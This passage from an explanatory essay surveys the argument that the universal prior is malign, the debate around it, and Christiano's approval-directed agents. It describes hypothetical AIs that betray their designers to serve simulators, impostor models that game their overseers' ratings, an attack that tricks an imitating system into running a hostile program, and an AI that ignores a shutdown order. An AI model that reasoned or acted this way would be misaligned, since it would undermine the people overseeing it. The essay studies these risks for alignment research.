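The rival's first 200 bits describe its own universe. Its inhabitants find our physics by searching, which makes the program slower but not longer. The 60 bits for the target specify which of about 2^60 important predictors they imitate. The anthropic update makes this entry much smaller than the 150 bits for the person's location.

The odds in favour of the rival are

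2^-300 / 2^-350 = 2^50, or about 1.1 quadrillion to 1.

If the rival needs another 100 bits, for example because its inhabitants can control only an awkward output channel, its length rises to 400 bits and the odds become 1.1 quadrillion to 1 in favour of the intended model. The odds are even when the rival needs 50 extra bits. With 45 extra bits they are 32 to 1 in favour of the rival, and with 55 they are 32 to 1 in favour of the intended model.

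Doubts about the inhabitants' motives may not remove the rival's lead. If only one civilisation in a million tried to influence the prior, the rival would need about 20 extra bits and would still lead by about a billion to one. Errors in the description lengths could easily matter more. Xu's range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for a universe with agents is 80 to 8,000 bits, so existing estimates are far too rough to show which program is shorter.

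### A person thinking in a sealed room

Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher, applies the argument to human thought in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*. She imagines people giving a universal prior a string of sensor data, x, and asking it to predict the next bits, which will come from a person who thinks for a year in a sealed room. An accurate prediction would immediately give everyone outside the result of a year's thought. Taylor doubts that this is the best way to use a predictor, but it makes a clear example.

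The room is a modest version of idealized reflection. Agents inside a rival hypothesis must first reproduce x. They can then replace the person's conclusions with their own message, which might manipulate the readers into giving the agents control of the system. When the person comes out a year later, everyone will see that the forecast was wrong, but the readers may already have acted on it.

Taylor first considers removing the agents' advantage. Ordinary Solomonoff induction cannot make the anthropic update, but researchers might invent a "naturalized" form of induction that can. Such a predictor would model itself as part of the physical world and infer its location there. In response to Taylor, one reader suggested letting hypotheses refer to the predictor's own source code in a few bits. The hypothesis "find the place where this code is running and read its input" would then be much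 shorter.

This allows what Taylor calls simulation warfare. Aliens who can guess x could build many naturalized predictors, give each of them x, and follow it with the message they want us to receive. If they build 999 for every real one, and our predictor assigns equal probability to being each of them, it will assign 99.9% probability to the aliens' message. This reasoning is sound, because most predictors that receive x do receive that message next.

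A predictor might be able to discount these copies if it could tell that the people in them were simulated. Taylor replies that the aliens could use real planets, where the people and the room would be as physical as ours. With whole galaxies available, the aliens could set up "zoos" that resemble planets where life evolved naturally, and use nanobots to influence what the person in the room says.

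A zoo still has less influence over the universe than a natural Earth, so Taylor considers weighting predictors by the importance of the decisions they inform. With 999 zoos, the natural Earth would have most of the weight if it counted for more than 999 times as much as each zoo. But someone has to define importance before the predictor has learned anything about the universe. If the definition overrates a worthless region of space, the aliens could give their zoos access to it and gain weight while giving up little. Taylor was pessimistic about getting the definition right, and reports that Christiano was too.

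The same reader argued that nobody would have to define importance by hand if the AI already had the right values. Such an AI would act as though it were on the natural Earth, because its choices there matter most. But an AI that learns its values by observing a human teacher relies on predictions of the teacher. As the reader acknowledged, attackers who control those predictions also control the values. The 2012 definition is circular in the same way, because its human model is supposed to supply the AI's values.

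The reader also suggested learning only from periods in which the hypotheses agree. These periods would be reasonably trustworthy because attackers have to predict the teacher correctly most of the time to keep their weight. Taylor considered this a decent approach if the AI only needs to learn instrumental goals, which the teacher wants as a means to something else. It would not recover the conclusions of a long reflection, because the honest and captured hypotheses are most likely to disagree about those.

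Taylor then considers limits on computing, since predicting a person in a room should not require thinking about aliens, and a hypothesis involving galaxies of zoos seems wasteful. A speed prior discourages this waste by penalising a program for the logarithm of its running time, so each doubling of the running time adds one bit to the penalty. In the illustrative count above, a rival that had to run 2^100 times longer than the intended model would be penalised an extra 100 bits and lose.

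However, Taylor thinks a rival program could avoid most of this computing by reasoning abstractly about the probability that Earth is in a zoo, much as people do when they discuss the problem. That reasoning might be both short and fast. One reader objected that the program would still have to simulate the aliens to know what they would send. The objection is convincing for a long, precisely worded message, but predicting a yes-or-no answer might take much less computing if the program could estimate what such aliens generally want.

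Xu describes another difficulty with speed limits, raised by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. A fast program may solve a problem by searching for a second program that solves it. Searching for a very efficient second program could take more time than that program would save, so the fastest method overall may use one that wastes some computation. That wasted computation could support an agent with its own aims.

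A stricter penalty might work better. Taylor reports Christiano's suggestion that neural networks without weight sharing are probably benign. In these networks, every step of computation has its own parameters, each of which must take the right value, so the penalty for additional computation is about the same as for additional description. Networks that reuse parameters avoid this penalty. A large enough convolutional network, which applies the same parameters across an image, can simulate the Game of Life, and Taylor thinks it has the same problem as Solomonoff induction.

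### What capture would do to the 2012 definition

In Christiano's 2012 definition, the human model H is the shortest program that matches the record of a person, and the AI's goal U is the number H submits after unlimited reflection. With the program lengths in the first count above, H would be the 300-bit rival, which would reproduce every recorded response. Once the imaginary computer displayed something the real person never saw, the inhabitants could stop imitating the person.

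Whoever captured the model would have the power that Christiano intended for the modelled human. They could choose to submit a high number only if the AI had served their aims. The AI would have no reason to object, because its only goal is to make U high, regardless of who chooses the number.

The AI could not calculate which program is shortest, so it would have to act on its beliefs about H. Suppose it assigns a 70% probability that agents with one particular aim have captured H, and 30% that H is a faithful human model. Whoever controls H submits 0.9 if the AI serves them and 0.1 otherwise. Serving humanity then has an expected value of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, compared with 0.66 for serving the agents. The AI would turn against its designers because of an abstract argument about program lengths, even if the argument were wrong and H were faithful.

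The result changes if the possible captors disagree. If the 70% is divided equally among ten civilisations with incompatible aims, serving any one of them is worth only 0.07 × 0.9 + 0.93 × 0.1 = 0.156. Serving humanity is still worth 0.34, so the AI would serve humanity. But this protection disappears if the civilisations agree on a compromise and all reward the AI for carrying it out. Christiano thought that civilisations competing for the same prior might well make such bargains.

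Xu discusses a similar use of the prior, which Christiano had suggested as a last resort for humanity. People would use the universal prior to construct a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes, and let it control the entire future. Because this decision is so important, Xu expects agents inside the prior to try especially hard to influence it. The resulting function would probably represent the values of some simulated universe. Human values might receive a share if civilisations trade.

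The designers' precautions would do little to prevent capture. If the designers collected more brain data, the inhabitants could copy that too. Choosing a wiser person or training them for the task would make no difference if someone else answered in their place. The designers also could not inspect H, because no real computer could find it. In Taylor's example, the person eventually leaves the room and reveals the substitution, but nobody will ever complete the reflection that H is supposed to model.

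## Objections to the capture argument and the replies

The capture argument requires agents inside a short program to identify people who use a universal prior and to send bits through a channel the agents cannot see. Their program must also be shorter than the intended hypothesis. Critics have challenged each of these requirements. Others accept them but deny that the result is a flaw in the prior. People on both sides doubt that anything similar would happen in a predictor that someone could build.

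### What the agents can find out

Nobody inside a computable universe can compute the universal prior. One critic argues that this defeats the agents' plan, because they search by simulation and will find only people who use an approximation. Anyone who builds an approximation for practical use wants answers soon, and so will favour fast programs. A program that simulates a whole universe to produce a few bits is extremely slow. The agents could therefore influence the exact prior, which nobody they can simulate uses, but would have almost no weight in the practical approximation.

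The critic adds that the agents would have to simulate themselves. If people in another universe run an approximation that includes the agents' program, then a simulation of those people contains the agents again, along with irrelevant galaxies at every level. The simulation always runs behind the original, so the agents would have sent their output long before the simulation showed anyone reading it.

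Defenders reply that the agents can reason about other universes without simulating them in full. Similarly, a chess program has to model an opponent that is modeling it, but it can play well by treating moves a few levels down as random. The critic answers that small errors may grow here, since each level contains a cruder approximation than the one above. Neither side had a formal model of the situation, though both wanted one.

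Part of this objection does not apply to Christiano's 2012 definition. The definition refers to the exact shortest program without requiring anyone to compute it, so people in a computable universe can adopt the definition. Agents elsewhere could simulate those people, although the agents would still have to guess which program is shortest.

### Sending a message through an unknown channel

Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, objects that the agents could not control their output even if they knew what they wanted to send. In *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* (2021), Cohen describes each program as a Turing machine with work tapes, which hold the universe and its inhabitants, and a separate output tape. The machine writes to the output tape but never reads it, so nothing on that tape affects the inhabitants or gives them evidence about the tape.

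In Cohen's example, the machine has 80 output instructions, each of which could be "write 0", "write 1" or "do nothing". Inhabitants who understand their own physics perfectly still face 3^80 equally likely possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty. More intelligence does not reduce this uncertainty. A beacon built at a special-looking place is no more likely to reach the output tape than anything else they might do.

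Christiano replied that most of these possibilities produce garbage, so the inhabitants can ignore them and try to use many of the others at once. Confusing 0 with 1 would also do them little harm. Suppose the data so far are 010...011 and they want people to predict a 1 next. If the machine swaps their symbols, its output starts with a 1, which contradicts the data immediately, so the machine loses all its weight and cannot lead people to predict a 0 instead. Not knowing which symbol is which halves the inhabitants' weight, but it also halves the weight of the intended hypothesis, because its rule for reading a camera has a swapped version too.

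Cohen later accepted that the inhabitants know something about the output, because short programs tend to produce output that is simple to describe in terms of the inhabitants' world. The inhabitants could make a particular string slightly more likely to be output by writing it somewhere. Cohen still expected their control to be very imprecise.

Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about the motives of a simulated universe's inhabitants. Inhabitants who believe that someone will run their universe only while its output matches the data have a strong reason never to lie. Cohen guessed that 31 out of 32 civilisations trying to control their output would be doing so to survive. Christiano answered that nobody runs all these programs. People who use a universal prior instead reason about what it contains, so a false forecast would not cause any universe to stop running.

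This answer creates another difficulty, because if the agents appear only in someone's reasoning, their choices matter only to the extent that the reasoner predicts them correctly. Christiano acknowledged that the argument "breaks down" if no agents act on this kind of connection. He thought the argument was most robust if the reasoner simulates the early history of some civilisations to see whether they commit to influencing the prior. Their inhabitants would then have an ordinary causal reason to make the commitment.

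### Which program is shorter

Most of the intended hypothesis's length is used to locate the right data in our universe, so an early critic asked why the agents would not need an equally awkward rule for reading their output. Christiano replied that the agents can choose the least awkward channel and that they gain from the anthropic update.

The critic also doubted that influence over a prior would be worth the enormous resources needed to simulate other universes, particularly if many civilisations were competing for that influence. Christiano replied that competition cannot make the prior safe. If few civilisations interfered, each could gain a great deal, so more would join in until the gains no longer justified the resources used. By then, manipulators would hold most of the prior's weight. The critic accepted this reply, but it assumes that the first manipulators can gain control using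 few resources.

Christiano conceded that some data may depend so closely on historical accidents that only an exact simulation, requiring a great deal of computation, would predict them well. The agents might then fail to match the real data, and the true prior could be safe. An AI that merely reasons about the prior would not benefit, because it could not tell an exact simulation from an inexact one any better than the agents could.

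Cohen thought a program without agents, which searches directly for strings that matter to people who use the prior, would be shorter than one with agents. It would also have no reason to deceive anyone. Cohen gave these estimates of the lengths, with ranges for where his best guess might move after another hour's thought.

| Part of the program | Best guess (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents evolve | 18 | 10–50 |
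| Output has not begun before they act | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess a usable channel | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to reproduce important data | 15 | 8–35 |
| They later decide to deceive | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total with agents | 96 | |
| Direct search without agents | 30 | 18–100 |

On the best guesses, the direct search leads by 66 bits, or about 74 billion billion to one. But the ranges are wide enough to reverse this, since the low estimates for the agents total 47 bits and the high estimate for the direct search is 100 bits.

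Christiano disputed several entries. The two decisions together account for 20 bits, which implies that only about one civilisation in a million would try to deceive anyone through the prior. He found this surprisingly low but "not totally indefensible". He also suggested replacing the first three rows with a program that scans possible worlds for signals that agents deliberately make easy to find. He expected such signals to be easier to specify than important uses of a universal prior.

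Cohen agreed that this change would save many bits and separately lowered his 40-bit estimate to 25. His first impression was that the two kinds of search differ in length by only 8 to 15 bits. The result therefore depends on whether "important prediction" or "deliberate signal" is shorter when translated into code, and neither researcher had written that code.

Cohen also objected to the idea that civilisations could save resources by acting only with some small probability, because this reduces the benefit as much as the resources used. Someone with a 1% chance of buying $100 shoes spends $1 on average but usually has no shoes. Christiano replied that influence over a forecast does not fall in proportion to weight. If the civilisations outweigh the intended hypothesis by 1,000 to 1, they have 99.9% of the total weight. Acting half the time leaves them with 99.8%, and acting 1% of the time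 still leaves them with about 91%. This works only if they start with a large lead, and on Cohen's figures they do not.

### Whether the prior is making a mistake

If most observers who see our data are in simulations whose owners plan to interfere, perhaps a good reasoner should expect interference. On this view, the universal prior reflects something true about our situation. David Matolcsi's *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) supports part of this view by deriving a similar result without a universal prior.

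Matolcsi imagines an oracle, an AI that honestly predicts what people will observe. Humanity asks it whether the President will be more satisfied in ten years if they fight a neighbouring alien civilisation or give in to its territorial demands. Ordinary calculation favours war. But the oracle reasons that simulations of such important moments take little compute and probably outnumber the real ones, that the simulators want to influence oracles like itself, and that their values are probably closer to the aliens' than to humanity's. So it predicts that the President will approve of giving in.

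Matolcsi argues that this prediction could be reasonable for the oracle and wrong for everyone else. Simulators who want to influence an oracle need to simulate only the oracle and what it observes. A farmer who loses his land to the aliens can therefore conclude that he is probably not in a simulation, since nobody would simulate his life in such detail for that purpose. The oracle cannot use his experience as evidence, because it would hear the same words from him in a simulation that included little else of his life.

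A reviewer of Xu's essay makes a related point with a story about wizards who summon a highly intelligent being to save their world. The being soon understands the world's physics, but it wonders why it is itself and not a milkmaid or a clump of water. Physics doesn't explain this, but a theory in which simulators care about the being's point of view does, so the being decides to serve the simulators. According to the reviewer, the being's reasoning requires a preference for simple explanations, enough reasoning power to estimate what other civilisations want, and hypotheses stated in terms of its own observations. None of these is unique to the universal prior.

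Some readers object that being in a simulation reveals nothing about the simulators' values, so an oracle would not know whom to please. Matolcsi replies that almost any simulators would favour handing power to an AI that works out what the likely simulators want and does it. The oracle then has less need to know their exact values, but it must still believe that simulators usually have this sort of plan.

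### Cole Wyeth's change of mind

In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth partly reverses his earlier rejection of the capture argument. He had thought that inference with the universal prior is correct, so anyone who uses it should accept the weight it gives to simulation hypotheses. In a comment on Matolcsi's essay, he had also called the arguments too informal, because program lengths are easy to miscalculate by intuition. Conversations at a conference, especially with Sam Eisenstat, persuaded him that the prior contains a mistake that attackers could exploit.

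The prior is mistaken in not assuming that a computer makes the predictions. It allows the data to come from anywhere, including the inside of a star or a random dust cloud, so the intended hypothesis must use bits to specify a sensor attached to a robot on an inhabited planet. Yet any predictor inside our universe must run on some physical system. If the prior assumed this, hypotheses would not have to explain why the predictor is inside a computer.

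The rival hypothesis appears to explain this unnecessary surprise. Its agents want to influence decision-makers, so they simulate places where someone is making predictions and ignore dust clouds. Wyeth is not sure that this saves more bits than the extra physics requires, and thinks any net saving must be small, because a description of a universe full of intelligent life already contains most of what is needed to specify "intelligence".

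Suppose, with invented numbers, that locating our predictor takes 100 bits, 80 of which only distinguish an important computer from ordinary matter. A rival hypothesis that avoids those 80 bits but needs 75 to specify its own physics is 5 bits shorter than the intended hypothesis. If the predictor already assumed that it was an important computer, the intended hypothesis would also avoid the 80 bits, and the rival would be 75 bits longer. Taylor's simulation warfare limits this remedy, because aliens could build many real computers that satisfy the same assumption.

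Wyeth also considers Wei Dai's version, which resembles Taylor's zoos. The attackers live under the same physics as their targets and build a trillion copies of the target planet. Each copy has roughly the same program length as the original, so together the copies have far more weight than the original. After interfering in one copy, the attackers can reuse its resources to build another that still matches the real planet's history.

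Wyeth replies that a complete hypothesis must also specify when the attackers will interfere. The number of short descriptions is limited, since programs of fewer than 20 bits can pick out only about a million moments. As more moments pass without interference, the predictor should learn that it is not in a simulation of this kind. But it could learn this slowly, and the threat might affect its decisions for many years.

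He also says that the attackers' universe must be simple and must produce intelligent life through its own physics, because a program with intelligence written into it would have no advantage over one that used the same description of intelligence to locate our predictor. Life must also evolve fairly quickly, since specifying a very late time may take too many bits. Abram Demski noticed this problem, and the obvious solutions seem to require writing a description of intelligence into the program.

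The inhabitants must then care strongly about influencing universes they can never visit, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake. They need enough computing power for the simulations and may have to coordinate with attackers in other universes, even though none of them can compute the prior that connects them. The target universe must be computable, and preferably simple, because the attackers would need many more simulations to include a complex one. People in the target universe must also be able to reason about the attackers, if only approximately.

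Wyeth concludes that the argument is not obviously wrong, but that even attackers who meet every condition have no dramatic initial advantage and lose weight over time. He guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". He does not calculate a probability for each condition. Some of the conditions overlap, so multiplying a separate penalty for each would make capture look less likely than it is.

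### Whether a different decision theory would help

Under updateless decision theory, an agent that believes it is probably in a simulation should still act as if it were not when its choices have much larger effects outside the simulation. Matolcsi similarly recommends asking oracles about expected value instead of the probability of an observation. Suppose an oracle is 99.9% sure that it is in a small simulation, but the decision would matter a million times more in the real world. The real world then counts for 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, compared with 0.999 for the simulation.

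In a 2016 exchange about Christiano's essay, one participant explained why this does not protect an AI that still has to learn its values. In the participant's example, an alien superintelligence called Mu simulates the AI, which is learning what to value by watching a human. Mu can replace the human with a "muman", which looks human but exists to teach Mu's values. As with Taylor's aliens, the AI would need the right values before it could tell which situations matter most.

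Another participant suggested that the AI could ignore all simulation hypotheses, but it is difficult to state formally which hypotheses those are. In one reply, a participant accepted that updateless decision theory solves only some of the problem, since every credible proposal for recovering an AI's goal still relies on something like the universal prior. The reply added that, for now, the problem was likely to be a "deal-breaker" for any attempt to analyse an AI formally. The participants may have disagreed about whether a deeper theory would remove it.

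In 2025, one reader of Wyeth's post proposed that an agent could refuse to do what the simulators want, which would leave them no reason to target it. Another answered that the agent needs beliefs about its situation before it can reason strategically, and its prior supplies those beliefs. Malign hypotheses would look to the agent like ordinary facts about the world. A policy of refusing threats helps only if the agent can recognise a threat, and a captured forecast might simply be that most actions will end in disaster.

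### Ideal and real predictors

No physical computer could search through programs as the universal prior does. One reader of Xu's essay estimated that if every atom in the universe checked one program per Planck time until the heat death of the universe, the search would reach programs of only about 800 bits. This would leave almost no time to run each program, let alone simulate a universe in which life evolves.

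A computable substitute could consider only programs below a fixed length that finish within a fixed time. A commenter on Wyeth's post favours this design because it still limits total error relative to any efficient predictor in its range. Another commenter replies that a program could stay within this error limit and still save its errors for important moments. The time limit would also exclude an exact simulation of our universe, so the best remaining program might be an efficient general learner, possibly with goals of its own.

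The first commenter thinks such a learner would be longer than the specific predictor it finds, since it has to contain or discover that predictor. The second thinks that in a complicated world, a method for learning could be much shorter than a description of what it learns. Both can be right for different tasks, because a general learner has little advantage in predicting ten zeros but a larger one in predicting everything a person might say.

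Another objection to the capture argument is that a predictor wastes resources if it finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself, because it could have applied that intelligence directly. A perfectly efficient predictor would not do this, but real learning algorithms are not perfectly efficient. The reviewer who told the story of the wizards agrees with Taylor that a predictor could infer what attackers want without simulating them. The reviewer therefore expects the problem to affect neural networks too, once they can reason well enough about other civilisations, and warns against relying on their inability to do so.

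People can follow the argument without obeying imagined simulators, which is some evidence against capture. One reader was confident that no theory about other universes would persuade him to stab his family. An AI might likewise stop and ask for help when an abstract argument conflicts with everything else it has learned, but it has to notice the conflict. If it pauses only when a hypothesis with at least one billionth of the weight conflicts with the leading one, it will never pause once a captured hypothesis leads all others by more than 30 bits, because the others fall below that threshold.

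Matolcsi doubts that the argument will matter in practice in the near or medium term, because more ordinary problems with building and using oracles will come first. Wyeth is unsure whether the question is relevant to alignment at all. These judgments seem reasonable for the version with distant civilisations, which requires a predictor to give substantial weight to very specific claims about other universes. They apply less to trained systems that develop their own aims, because that can happen without any civilisation outside our universe. They also give little reassurance about the 2012 definition, because its human model is the result of an ideal search, even if the AI reasoning about it is limited.

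More precise work could settle some of these disputes. Researchers could choose a programming language and look for short programs that produce life, or write Cohen's direct search and compare its length with that of a program containing agents. They could also mathematically model agents who try to predict a predictor that contains them, to find out how much control the agents have over its output. For neural networks, researchers would need to find out whether training ever favours an internal process that predicts well because accurate prediction serves its own goals. We have only our own civilisation to study, so it is much harder to test whether distant civilisations would want to influence a prior.

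## Approval-directed agents

In December 2014, Christiano proposed an AI that would predict how a particular person would rate each available action, then take the one with the highest predicted rating, rather than pursue a goal of its own. He called this approval-directed behaviour. *Approval directed agents*, a copy of his essay on the technical explanation website Arbital, calls the agent Arthur and the person Hugh. Hugh is the overseer, the person whose judgments guide the system.

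### From outcomes to actions

For each possible action, the agent, Arthur, estimates the rating that his human overseer, Hugh, would give it after considering it at length. These ratings are hypothetical, and Hugh usually doesn't give any. He can therefore oversee many agents at once, and designers can suppose that he has a long time to think, powerful computers, assistants, or the benefit of hindsight.

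The notation of *Indirect decision theory* shows what changes. With U(w), the score for a possible world, the agent picks the action a with the highest E[U(w) | do(a)]. To define that quantity, designers need a probability distribution over worlds and a theory of what "do(a)" means. Approval-direction uses a score for actions instead:

U'(a) = how good Hugh would judge action a to be, after reflection.

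The agent picks the action with the highest E[U'(a)], and Hugh handles the probabilities and decision theory while he reflects. Christiano admitted that this feels like a cheat. The AI still has to reason about consequences, which takes as much computation as before, but its designers no longer have to settle the philosophical questions in advance.

Arthur, an approval-directed chess player, makes moves that his overseer Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best moves. Arthur does something only if it looks good to both of them, so the weaker of the two limits how well Arthur plays. Christiano partly addresses this by having Hugh rate smaller decisions, such as which line of play to examine next. Hugh could hypothetically think hard about each of billions of these decisions, which together could produce better chess than he could play himself.

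### The bridge example

The results depend on how Hugh rates. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. It also thinks that Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh gives the best action a rating of 1 and everything else 0, the expected ratings are

crossing: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

staying: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01.

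Arthur crosses, and would still cross if the chance of collapse were 49%. This way of rating rewards Arthur for being probably right, regardless of how bad it would be to be wrong.

Christiano gives two remedies. Hugh can judge the decision by what Arthur knew, and give crossing a high rating only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. Staying then gets a rating of 1 even if the bridge would have held. Or Hugh can make his ratings reflect the stakes. If he gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for a collapse and 0.995 for staying, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur stays. The penalty for caution has to be very small, because Arthur would cross if Hugh rated staying at 0.95.

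Christiano thought Hugh should probably do both. To judge a decision by what Arthur knew, Hugh has to understand which possibilities Arthur considered. This matters more with hindsight, because the problem arises only when Hugh knows more than Arthur.

### Three definitions of approval

Designers have to define Hugh's approval in code, and the definition depends on what sort of predictor they have. It is easiest to write if the predictor can assign a probability to any sentence in ordinary language. Designers then ask what Hugh would answer if he understood the situation and had a few hours to rate action a from 0 to 1, and they repeat the question for every action. To get a more powerful overseer, they describe one in the question. The system still relies implicitly on a prior, which the definition doesn't specify, when it extends what it learned in training to a conversation that never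 takes place.

At the other extreme, the predictor can evaluate only exact mathematical statements, such as "algorithm A returns output y on input x". It lacks a concept of a person, so the designers must write Hugh's approval as an algorithm. Christiano pointed to definitions he had already written, but said he was "pretty hesitant" about them. If designers use the human model from 2012, they also keep its reliance on the shortest matching program. The AI can't run the algorithm, so it also needs a prior over mathematical facts to guess the result.

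The third kind of predictor learns from labelled examples. Arthur maintains a probabilistic model of its observations and of the approval for each action at each time. Hugh sometimes enters a rating, which can be for a past moment or an action that Arthur did not take, and Arthur updates the model. Many explanations fit the ratings Hugh has entered but imply different ratings in other cases, so Arthur's predictions depend on its prior over explanations. A universal prior includes every program as a possible explanation. With a neural network, the choice among explanations depends on the network's design and training.

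Christiano was least comfortable with the third case, learning from examples, and would not have used it when the stakes were high. He later came to believe that approval-direction could work for systems trained almost entirely by gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a neural network to reduce its errors. Such systems are closest to the third case.

### Scaling the overseer and the agent together

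An overseer of fixed ability would eventually hold the agent back. Christiano proposes starting with a simple agent and a simple overseer and improving both. The agent, Arthur, could advise the overseer, Hugh, on how to define a better overseer, help him while he rates actions, or oversee a more powerful successor.

The second of these happens almost automatically if Hugh can consult Arthur before answering. Hugh also oversees the copy of Arthur that he consults, and can ask Arthur for help with that too. Arthur becomes a better assistant as it learns from the ratings, which makes Hugh a more capable overseer. Christiano expected this process to reach a good result if the early overseers approve of moving to stronger ones and can recognise real improvements. This requires less than a perfect overseer at the start, but an overseer who mistakes a clever manipulator for an improvement would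 hand over control to it. Christiano later developed the idea into a training method called iterated amplification.

### Advantages over full indirect normativity

Christiano still considered indirect normativity the most credible general approach to defining a powerful agent's goals. He objected to it mainly on practical grounds, because an overseer who judges outcomes must be able, at least in principle, to evaluate the entire future of the universe, which is far more than early AI systems would need.

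Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, a later essay by Christiano, explains why judging actions is easier. Suppose an AI must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. With enough reflection, people could find out which one, but to guide the AI, the overseer only needs to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond given what the AI knows. The overseer therefore needs to know only as much as the AI does. People could actually do this much reflection, with help from AI assistants, and use the results as training data. Christiano wrote that this turns a very speculative scheme into one that people could build immediately.

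He also wanted to avoid locking in mistakes. A goal-directed AI with the wrong goal, decision theory or prior may never correct it. An approval-directed AI can change its own reasoning, and even its overseer, if the overseer would approve. It has to use some prior to predict approval, but it has no reason to make future AIs use the same one, and would leave that choice to the overseer. This improves on the 2012 definition, in which only the human model could correct its own mistakes. But the AI still uses its current prior to predict whether the overseer would want a different one. If that prediction is badly wrong, the AI may never correct the prior.

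Errors should also do less harm. If Hugh is apathetic and rates everything superficially, Arthur will do mediocre work and people will soon notice. An AI with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the problem and resist correction. For example, an AI might think it could serve people better by ignoring an order to shut down. An approval-directed AI would shut down if it expected the overseer to rate that more highly.

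Finally, approval-direction reduces the risk that reflection will change the person doing it. Christiano thought this risk was particularly serious for his 2012 scheme, with its "truly outlandish process of reflection", and much less serious for someone thinking for a few hours at a desk under normal conditions. Short periods of reflection are easier to predict and leave less time for unexpected lines of thought.

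### Act-based agents

In another essay on Arbital, Christiano groups approval-directed agents with two similar designs: imitation learners, which do what the user would tell them to, and narrow value learners, which do what the user would prefer them to. He calls all three "act-based" because they rely on people's short-term preferences about what to do next. In chess, a short-term preference might be to castle now, while broader preferences concern winning the game or living a fulfilling life.

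Christiano compares the correct interpretation of human preferences to a point surrounded by a huge crater of "good enough" behaviour. An AI with only a vague understanding of people can guess that they would disapprove of being killed or manipulated and would like it to ask questions. If it acts on these guesses, people can gradually correct its other mistakes.

Yudkowsky objected that a predictor might conclude that humans approve of whatever maximises expected utility, and then get the utility function or the decision theory slightly wrong. If a plan that kills its users scored well under this faulty theory, the predictor could expect them to approve of it. Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction about a human. He accepted that his reply depends on whether the prediction would look as bad to a machine as it does to people, who have the advantage of being human.

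Ryan Carey, another commenter, pointed out that the crater may exist only among the kinds of actions humans normally take. An agent that searches widely for the highest predicted approval may find a strange action on which its predictions are wrong. Christiano's argument works better for an agent that picks from a few ordinary options than for one that searches a very large space.

### Capture through the ratings

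In 2014, Christiano considered what would happen if Hugh, the intended overseer, accidentally specified the wrong one. A rational impostor would approve of actions that look reasonable to Hugh, because otherwise Hugh would fix the mistake and the impostor would lose its influence. Christiano expected most failed specifications to be harmless, since a failed attempt to describe Hugh would probably not describe some other intelligent being. He listed possible exceptions, which he said "mostly seem quite obscure", and thought learning from examples was especially likely to have problems.

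There are three exceptions. First, someone else might enter false ratings. Because Arthur tries to predict ratings that may arrive later, it could begin to obey the intruder before the intruder has entered any. In the worst case, this obedience gives the intruder the chance to enter them. Second, Arthur might come to believe it is in a simulation whose owner wants to manipulate it. Third, the simplest explanation of Hugh's judgments might be a short program that mimics them to influence Arthur.

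The mimicking program is a case of predictor capture, which Christiano described here two years before he published the full argument about universal priors. The program replaces the learned model of Hugh's ratings instead of the 2012 human model H.

The impostor program is less secure in this position, however, because someone can ask Hugh for his rating, whereas nobody can ever check H. If Hugh rates an action himself and the program's prediction was false, the program loses its weight. It can do serious damage only if Arthur takes an irreversible action before anyone asks Hugh.

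This kind of capture can happen without a universal prior or a distant civilisation. Arbital's *Of simulations and inductive definitions* describes a system, A, that imitates its user and hands 1% of its decisions to a human. One day A receives a message telling it to run a program, P. P creates N copies of A in its present state, but replaces the human in those copies with a program that always answers "run P". The message also says there is a small probability, ε, that this attack is already under way.

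A real human would discard the message. But if ε is one in a million and N is a billion, the expected number of simulated copies is at least 1,000, compared with one real A. If A reasons by counting copies, it will be about 99.9% sure that it is simulated, predict that the "human" would run P, and therefore run P itself.

Christiano suggests several defences. Designers could train A on examples in which it should ignore its copies, though an attacker might simulate the training too. A million AI systems could share their corrections, so that all of them quickly learn from one system's mistake. A separate watchdog could also consult a human whenever an action has more than a one-in-a-million chance of being a critical failure. This threshold corresponds to about 20 bits of evidence. The watchdog would work even if it were almost certain it was in a simulation, as long as its remaining doubt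 exceeded the threshold. However, constant monitoring could take a lot of resources.

Christiano was most hopeful about understanding how an AI thinks and training it not to let the possible existence of copies of itself change how it acts. He knew of no reliable way to rule out the problem, but he thought it was probably not a deal-breaker and did not think it justified large changes in research priorities.

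Yudkowsky took the problem more seriously, recommending in Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* that most AIs not think about distant superintelligences at all. Christiano thought it futile to try to stop a sophisticated AI from having thoughts that people can have. He distinguished an AI that makes a few simulation-related errors, which people can correct, from one so convinced it is in a simulation that it makes tens of thousands. He called the second case a failure of learning, because after a hundred false alarms the AI should conclude that it is not in a simulation.

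Yudkowsky asked whether these would be errors. If a superintelligence really does run a million copies of the AI, the AI's belief that it may be simulated is reasonable, and methods that remove only false beliefs will not remove it. Feedback still helps, but as with Wei Dai's copied planets, the attacker can run more simulations that differ from reality only at a later point. Designers therefore also need to limit the damage from any single mistake.

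### Goals inside the predictor

A system whose outward behavior is approval-directed can still have internal goals. Arthur, the agent, might choose one calculation over another because it helps to predict Hugh, the overseer, and predicting Hugh is already a simple goal. In 2014, Christiano thought this was probably the most important issue to investigate next.

Christiano's answer was that Arthur could also choose its calculations by approval, performing those that Hugh would rate highly. Approval can't guide every operation, because predicting Hugh's approval itself requires moving data around inside a computer. At that level Arthur follows its program, as a goal-directed system would. Christiano also hoped that internal approval would stop Arthur from exploiting Hugh's mistakes, because Hugh would not approve of a search for them. One critic replied that this only moves the mistakes down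 a level, since Hugh can also misjudge a calculation.

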